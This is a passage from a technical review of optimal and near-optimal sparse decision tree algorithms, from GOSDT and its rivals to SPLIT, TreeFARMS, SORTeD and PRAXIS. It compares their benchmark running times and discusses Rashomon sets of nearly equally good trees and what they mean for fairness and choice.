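| Bar coupons (who accepts an offer) | 1,913 | 14 |
| COMPAS, selected columns | 5,020 | 85 |
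| COMPAS, all columns | 12,382 | 647 |
| FICO | 1,000 | 1,407 |

Lin and colleagues increased the number of features or cases until the solvers repeatedly ran out of time. They plot the running times but don't list them in seconds. GOSDT was several orders of magnitude faster than DL8.5, which was also written in C++. BinOCT never finished. On the two smaller datasets, running time grew only logarithmically with the number of cases. It grew roughly factorially with the number of features for every optimal method, although GOSDT could usually handle more features than the others. Lin and colleagues recommend GOSDT for a small or medium number of features, and write that it easily handles tens of thousands of cases.

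GOSDT and DL8.5 solved different problems in this comparison. DL8.5 minimized only training errors, for trees of depth up to five, which can have 32 leaves. GOSDT used λ = 1/32 (misprinted as 0.3125 in the captions), so every extra leaf had to add more than three percentage points of accuracy. Under this penalty, an optimal tree that is ten points more accurate than a single leaf can have at most four leaves. Lin and colleagues argue that GOSDT has the harder task because it searches over many tree sizes, but such a high penalty also lets it discard most of them quickly.

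GOSDT's lead over OSDT was much smaller. It was only slightly faster on the larger datasets, even though it was written in C++, which usually runs far faster than OSDT's Python. PyGOSDT was a little slower than OSDT. In a separate test with λ = 0.005, both versions of GOSDT generally completed their proofs before OSDT did. On Tic-Tac-Toe, PyGOSDT finished well ahead of the C++ version even though it does not prioritize passing bounds to parents, so the best search order evidently depends on the data.

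Another experiment compared trees with equal numbers of leaves. On Tic-Tac-Toe with 16 leaves, GOSDT's tree had a training accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 86.9% for DL8.5 and 82.4% for BinOCT. On Monk 2 with seven leaves, GOSDT reached 79.3% and DL8.5 76.3%. DL8.5 and BinOCT were not designed to keep the number of leaves small, and BinOCT's Tic-Tac-Toe tree repeated splits it had already made.

Later solvers by other groups make a harder test, but they too differ in what they optimize:

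| Solver | What it minimizes | Limit on the tree | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL8.5 (2020) | Training errors | Maximum depth | Yes/no |
| GOSDT (2020) | Errors plus λ per leaf, or other measures | None apart from λ | Yes/no |
| MurTree (2020) | Training errors | Maximum depth and number of questions | Yes/no |
| STreeD (2023) | Errors, or other measures that allow subtrees to be solved separately | Maximum depth and number of questions | Yes/no |
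| Branches (2025) | Errors plus λ per question | None apart from λ | Categories, including more than two values |
| ConTree (2025) | Training errors | Maximum depth | Numerical |

STreeD is a more general successor to MurTree from the same group. Both can also work with a penalty per question, which allowed Chaouki and colleagues to time four solvers on one objective. With yes/no features a tree always has one more leaf than it has questions, so this objective has the same optimal trees as GOSDT's. Each solver had five minutes. Some of the results, in seconds, were:

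| Dataset | λ | STreeD | GOSDT | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Monk 2 | 0.001 | over 300 | 91.9 | 14.2 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe* | 0.005 | 207 | 57.8 | 16.3 |
| Car Evaluation* | 0.005 | over 300 | 21.1 | 26.6 |
| Balance* | 0.005 | over 300 | 162 | 190 |
| Nursery* | 0.01 | over 300 | over 300 | 24.9 |
| Mushroom | 0.01 | 10.8 | over 300 | over 300 |

*Encoded with one category of each feature left out.

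MurTree was often the fastest, but the version tested returned trees that were not optimal on several datasets, so its times are not comparable. GOSDT was faster than STreeD on most of the datasets, though seldom as much as ten times faster where both finished. The test also put STreeD at a disadvantage, because STreeD searches one path to the bottom before trying the next and Chaouki and colleagues allowed it a depth of 20. On Mushroom, where the best tree has only three questions, STreeD was at least 27 times faster than GOSDT because it uses a routine from MurTree that solves the last two levels of a tree directly.

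Branches beat GOSDT on all but two of the datasets, despite being written in Python. On Monk 1, it needed 146 iterations and GOSDT needed 83,928. Yet Branches identifies subproblems by their conditions, as DL8.5 does, rather than by support sets. Its advantage comes from always extending the tree that currently looks most promising, so on these data a better search order helped more than support sets. However, Chaouki and colleagues treated every feature as categorical, and support sets should matter more when one column produces dozens of overlapping thresholds.

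The ConTree paper reports a speed-up of one or more orders of magnitude over Quant-BnB, an earlier solver that also works directly on numerical data. ConTree counts cases to rule out thresholds without testing them. If the best tree with a given threshold makes 50 more errors than the best tree so far, no threshold that moves 50 or fewer cases to the other side can improve on the best tree so far. This is close to GOSDT's argument about similar splits, but ConTree applies it to the sorted column, so it doesn't need a separate feature for each threshold.

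Larger datasets remain difficult for exact methods. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) ran STreeD and DL8.5 on five datasets with 230 to 758 yes/no features and up to 786,363 cases, minimizing training errors with a ten-minute limit. STreeD's median time was 7 seconds at depth two and 98 seconds at depth three. At depth four its median run hit the limit, and at greater depths it returned no tree. DL8.5 ran out of time in 23 of 25 runs at depth four.

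Tu and Fan made STreeD up to 121 times faster by merging cases that are identical on a chosen subset of the features. They cite GOSDT's handling of duplicate cases as a precedent. The resulting tree is provably optimal only for that subset. They did not time GOSDT, so their experiment does not show how it would compare on data of this size.

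## Faster near-optimal trees and sets of good trees, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the lab began to give up parts of the proof of optimality so that its algorithms would run faster on large datasets. In 2022 it also began to look for every tree that scores almost as well as the best one.

### Guesses from a boosted model

In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) speed up GOSDT and DL8.5 with guesses from a boosted model, which is the sum of many small trees. Boosted models are quick to train and usually accurate, but too complicated to read.

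One guess is which thresholds to keep. The program collects every threshold in the boosted trees, then repeatedly drops the least important one and retrains the model until training accuracy falls. The search uses only the remaining thresholds. This guess saves the most time, because full binarization turns nine columns of data on Dutch offenders into 53,890 yes/no features.

McTavish and colleagues also guess how deep to search, and add that guess to GOSDT as a depth limit. They prove that single trees of depth 11 are at least as flexible as a boosted model of ten depth-three trees. That is too deep to search exactly, and their experiments mostly used limits of five or less. A loose limit can even slow GOSDT down, because the algorithm can then reuse an answer only if both the cases and the remaining depth match.

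The last guess is how low the error in a subproblem can go. For a set of cases s, the guessed lower bound is

guess(s) = λ + (errors of the boosted model on s, as a share of all training cases)

The search treats a subproblem as solved once it finds a subtree that scores this well, even if a better one might exist.

The search still has a guarantee relative to the boosted model. Suppose the model, retrained on the remaining thresholds, has training error e, and some tree with h leaves makes the same predictions on the training cases. If the depth limit allows that tree, the search returns a tree with R of at most e + λh.

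An optimality gap of zero no longer proves that the tree is optimal, because the best tree may need a threshold that the program has dropped, or a guessed bound may be too high and rule that tree out. McTavish and colleagues show that the guessed bounds raise R by at most the share of training cases that the boosted model gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. But a user cannot calculate that share without knowing the optimal tree.

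On two of their seven datasets, McTavish and colleagues used boosted trees with only one split each. Such a model adds up the separate effects of the features, so it cannot learn XOR. In the 16-case example, it would rely on x3 alone, and the program would drop x1 and x2. The search would then return the two-leaf greedy tree, with an R of 0.29 instead of 0.08. The guarantee would still hold, since 0.25 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.29, but it is only as good as the boosted model. McTavish and colleagues advise checking that model's accuracy first.

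On real data, with a depth limit of five and every threshold available, GOSDT and DL8.5 reached the 30-minute time limit or ran out of memory. GOSDT took 35 seconds on one split of the COMPAS data when it used guessed thresholds and lower bounds, and its nine-leaf tree classified 69.6% of test cases correctly.

### SPLIT: exact at the top, greedy at the bottom

Babbar and colleagues start from an observation about where greedy choices do harm. They listed the near-optimal trees for six datasets and found that splits further from the root were generally more likely to be the ones a greedy program would choose. Exact search therefore matters most near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, works as follows:

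1. Choose a lookahead depth, such as two for a tree of depth five.
2. Run GOSDT's search down to that depth. For each set of cases that gets there, grow a greedy tree and use its score as both the lower and the upper bound, so that the search goes no deeper.
3. Keep the best top part, discard the greedy subtrees below it, and use GOSDT to find the optimal subtree for each branch.

Step 3 is affordable because a top part of depth two has at most four branches to finish.

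In the 16-case example, a lookahead of one is enough. With x1 at the root, the greedy program picks x2 on both sides and the tree scores 0.08. With x3 at the root, it stops with a score of 0.29, so SPLIT chooses x1. If the label were the XOR of three features, a lookahead of one would fail as a greedy program does, and SPLIT would need a lookahead of two.

For trees of depth d on k features, the worst-case time of a full search grows roughly as k^d. SPLIT is fastest with a lookahead of (d − 1)/2, which for depth five makes its time grow as k³ instead of k⁵.

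LicketySPLIT, a faster variant, looks ahead one split at a time. It tries each feature at the root, completes each resulting tree greedily, and keeps the feature with the best result. It then does the same on each side of the split. With n cases, its running time is at most proportional to nk²d².

Babbar and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 100 times with negligible loss. They tested nine datasets with about 40 to 100 yes/no features each, after threshold guessing, and mostly used a depth limit of five. On Washington bicycle rental data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar penalized error on test data. The largest speed-ups came with small values of λ, which allow larger trees. With large values, all the methods took about a second and SPLIT was sometimes the slowest.

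To measure the loss, Babbar and colleagues cut most of the datasets to between 20 and 25 features so that they could also compute the true optimum. Even LicketySPLIT could come within 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) of the lowest possible R. The loss looks negligible on these data, but SPLIT does not report an optimality gap, so a user cannot tell whether it did as well on a new dataset.

### From one tree to all the good ones

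The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. A Rashomon set contains all of these models. For sparse trees, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it as every tree with

R ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest possible R)

where the user chooses the margin ε. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the whole set.

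TreeFARMS runs GOSDT once to find the lowest R, which sets the cutoff. It then searches again, discarding a subproblem only if its lower bound is above the cutoff. It also switches off the λ rules for leaves and splits that GOSDT shares with OSDT, because they hold for optimal trees but could remove near-optimal ones. Finally, it combines every pair of left and right subtrees whose scores add up to at most the cutoff.

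On the COMPAS data with λ = 0.005 and ε = 0.15, the set of good trees has about 10^12 members. TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping subtrees that have the same score, and it can draw random samples from sets too large to store.

The Delft group behind MurTree and STreeD made exact listing faster and more flexible. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SORTeD, that produces trees in order from best score to worst, so a user can ask for the best thousand without guessing a suitable ε. SORTeD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for every subproblem and finds the next tree by moving one step down the list on either the left or the right of a split. Below a root split on x1 in the 16-case example, each side's list starts with scores of 0.04 and 0.06, so the scores for whole trees start with 0.08 and 0.10. SORTeD also uses MurTree's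 fast routine for trees of depth two, and was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

RESPLIT, which Babbar and colleagues published with SPLIT, is an approximate method. It finds top parts of trees that score well enough when completed greedily, then uses TreeFARMS to list the shallow subtrees that could go below them. Babbar and colleagues used it to measure how much each feature matters across all the good trees, with ten resampled versions of each dataset. On the bicycle data this took 194 seconds instead of nearly four hours, and the results were almost identical. The trees themselves were less reliable. All 27 that RESPLIT returned for COMPAS belonged to the true set of good trees, but only 243 of 460 did for a dataset on HIV.

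### PRAXIS

An exact solver with loose lower bounds may spend most of its time in places that contain no good trees.

PRAXIS, the 2026 algorithm by Heile and colleagues, instead tests each split by using a modified LicketySPLIT to quickly build a real stand-in tree on each side. It discards the split if the two trees' scores add up to more than the cutoff. Otherwise, the split and its two stand-ins already form a tree that belongs to the set, so every split that PRAXIS explores leads to at least one good tree.

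This limits the work per tree. For a Rashomon set of |S| trees, the running time is at most proportional to |S| × nk³d³. TreeFARMS, SORTeD and RESPLIT take exponential time per tree in the worst case.

PRAXIS can miss trees because a stand-in may be too poor to meet the cutoff even when a better subtree would meet it. To miss fewer, when PRAXIS finds a better subtree on one side of a split, it uses the improvement to loosen the limit for the other side and searches there again.

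Heile and colleagues timed all four algorithms on one processor core, with a limit of 90 hours and 200 GB of memory. These are some of the times in seconds for λ = 0.005, ε = 0.01 and a maximum depth of five:

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 2 | 601 | 17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | not finished |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 6.95 | 357 |
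| Student (who passes a course) | 649 | 48 | 0.12 | 8.23 | 5.54 | 24,661 |
| Credit (who defaults) | 30,000 | 225 | 65.1 | 3,844 | 96,519 | not finished |
| Churn (which customers leave) | 5,000 | 472 | 373 | 57,448 | 300,645 | not finished |
| Higgs (particle collisions) | 11,000,000 | 84 | 13,787 | not finished | not finished | not finished |

On COMPAS, PRAXIS was about 2,500 times faster than TreeFARMS and 50 times faster than SORTeD. It also used 0.13 GB of memory, compared with 15 GB for TreeFARMS.

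In the main comparison, with ε = 0.03, PRAXIS recovered an average of at least 98% of the set on every dataset where an exact list was available, and all of it on most. In a wider test that included smaller values of λ, the lowest averages were about 87%, on Monk 2 and the Madeline benchmark. Nearly all the missed trees had scores close to the cutoff. On Churn and an electricity dataset, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than RESPLIT's best.

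PRAXIS can also find a single tree quickly. With ε = 0.03, its best tree matched the optimum from STreeD on every dataset where both finished. With ε = 0, a faster setting, it missed the optimum in five of nearly 150 runs, by at most 2%. On data about the popularity of news articles, PRAXIS found the optimal tree in three minutes, while STreeD took 20 hours, although only STreeD could prove that the tree was optimal.

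### If many trees are almost as good

Large Rashomon sets weaken the case for a single optimal tree. If a trillion trees score almost as well on the COMPAS data, the tree with the lowest R may rank first by chance. A court would then have little reason to choose it over the others, even with a proof that it is optimal. Xin and colleagues agree, writing that the idea of providing only one "optimal" model "makes little sense", and propose that algorithms find all the good models so that people can choose among them.

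The strength of the objection depends on ε. In the COMPAS data that Heile and colleagues used, the lowest R at λ = 0.005 is 0.347, so a margin of 1% allows trees up to 0.35 percentage points worse. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 4,966 people is about 0.7 points. It is smaller for the difference between two trees that mostly agree, but a dataset this size is still too small to rank such close trees reliably.

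A 15% margin, as in the set of a trillion trees, allows a loss of about five points, which is more than the average gap of one to two points between greedy and optimal trees. Many of the trillion may therefore be clearly worse than the best, and someone who picks freely among them could lose everything the optimization gained.

Counting trees also overstates the choice available, because trees that look different can make identical predictions. In the 16-case example with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.104 and ten trees qualify. Two of them have four leaves, one with x1 at the root and one with x2. The other eight add a needless split on x3 below one of the leaves. All ten make the same prediction in every case. The lab calls this predictive equivalence and studied it in a 2025 paper, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. Heile and colleagues explain that all four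 algorithms keep trees with needless splits, although a user can filter those trees out afterwards.

The choice among equivalent trees can still matter to the user. If a tree splits on x3 and that value is missing, the user may be unable to get a prediction, even though the prediction does not depend on x3. A measure of importance based on the root split would also rank x1 higher in one four-leaf tree and x2 higher in the other.

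Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, study trees that help a business decide how much stock to order. Two trees that fit the data almost equally well can send the same new case to different leaves, and so base the order on different past cases. Bonasera and Pisinger look for the order that still meets its cost targets under the widest possible set of near-optimal trees. On restaurant data, this reduced the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes by 8.3% compared with using the optimal tree alone, with no significant difference in the overall average. In a court, the same kind of disagreement would mean that a defendant's risk label depends on which of two equally good trees the court uses.

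The lab replies that people can choose among the good trees for reasons that R leaves out, such as fairness or knowledge of the subject. Part of this follows from having the full list, since a program can search it for the tree with the smallest difference in error rates between two groups, or for one that does not use age. If TreeFARMS or SORTeD lists the whole set and no tree in it meets a requirement, no tree within that margin does, for the given features, λ and depth. Finding a single optimal tree cannot establish that, and neither can PRAXIS, since it may miss a tree that meets the requirement. Very large sets are slow to check, and a trillion trees would take almost 12 days at a million a second.

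The experiments on these algorithms mostly don't measure whether people make better decisions when they can choose from a set of good trees. Xin and colleagues use the set to measure the importance of features, to find good trees for balanced accuracy and the F-score, and to find good trees for parts of the data. The tests of SPLIT and PRAXIS measure speed, accuracy and how much of the set the algorithms recover. Arslan and colleagues come closer by also scoring the trees in a set on a fairness measure. Their results show that a program can find trees that are both accurate and fair, but not that judges or doctors would choose well among them.

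Choosing among many good trees also carries risks. An organization could pick the tree that suits its interests and truthfully say that it is almost as accurate as the best one. The tree that looks fairest among millions may look that way partly by chance, so its fairness needs to be checked on cases that were not used to find or choose it.
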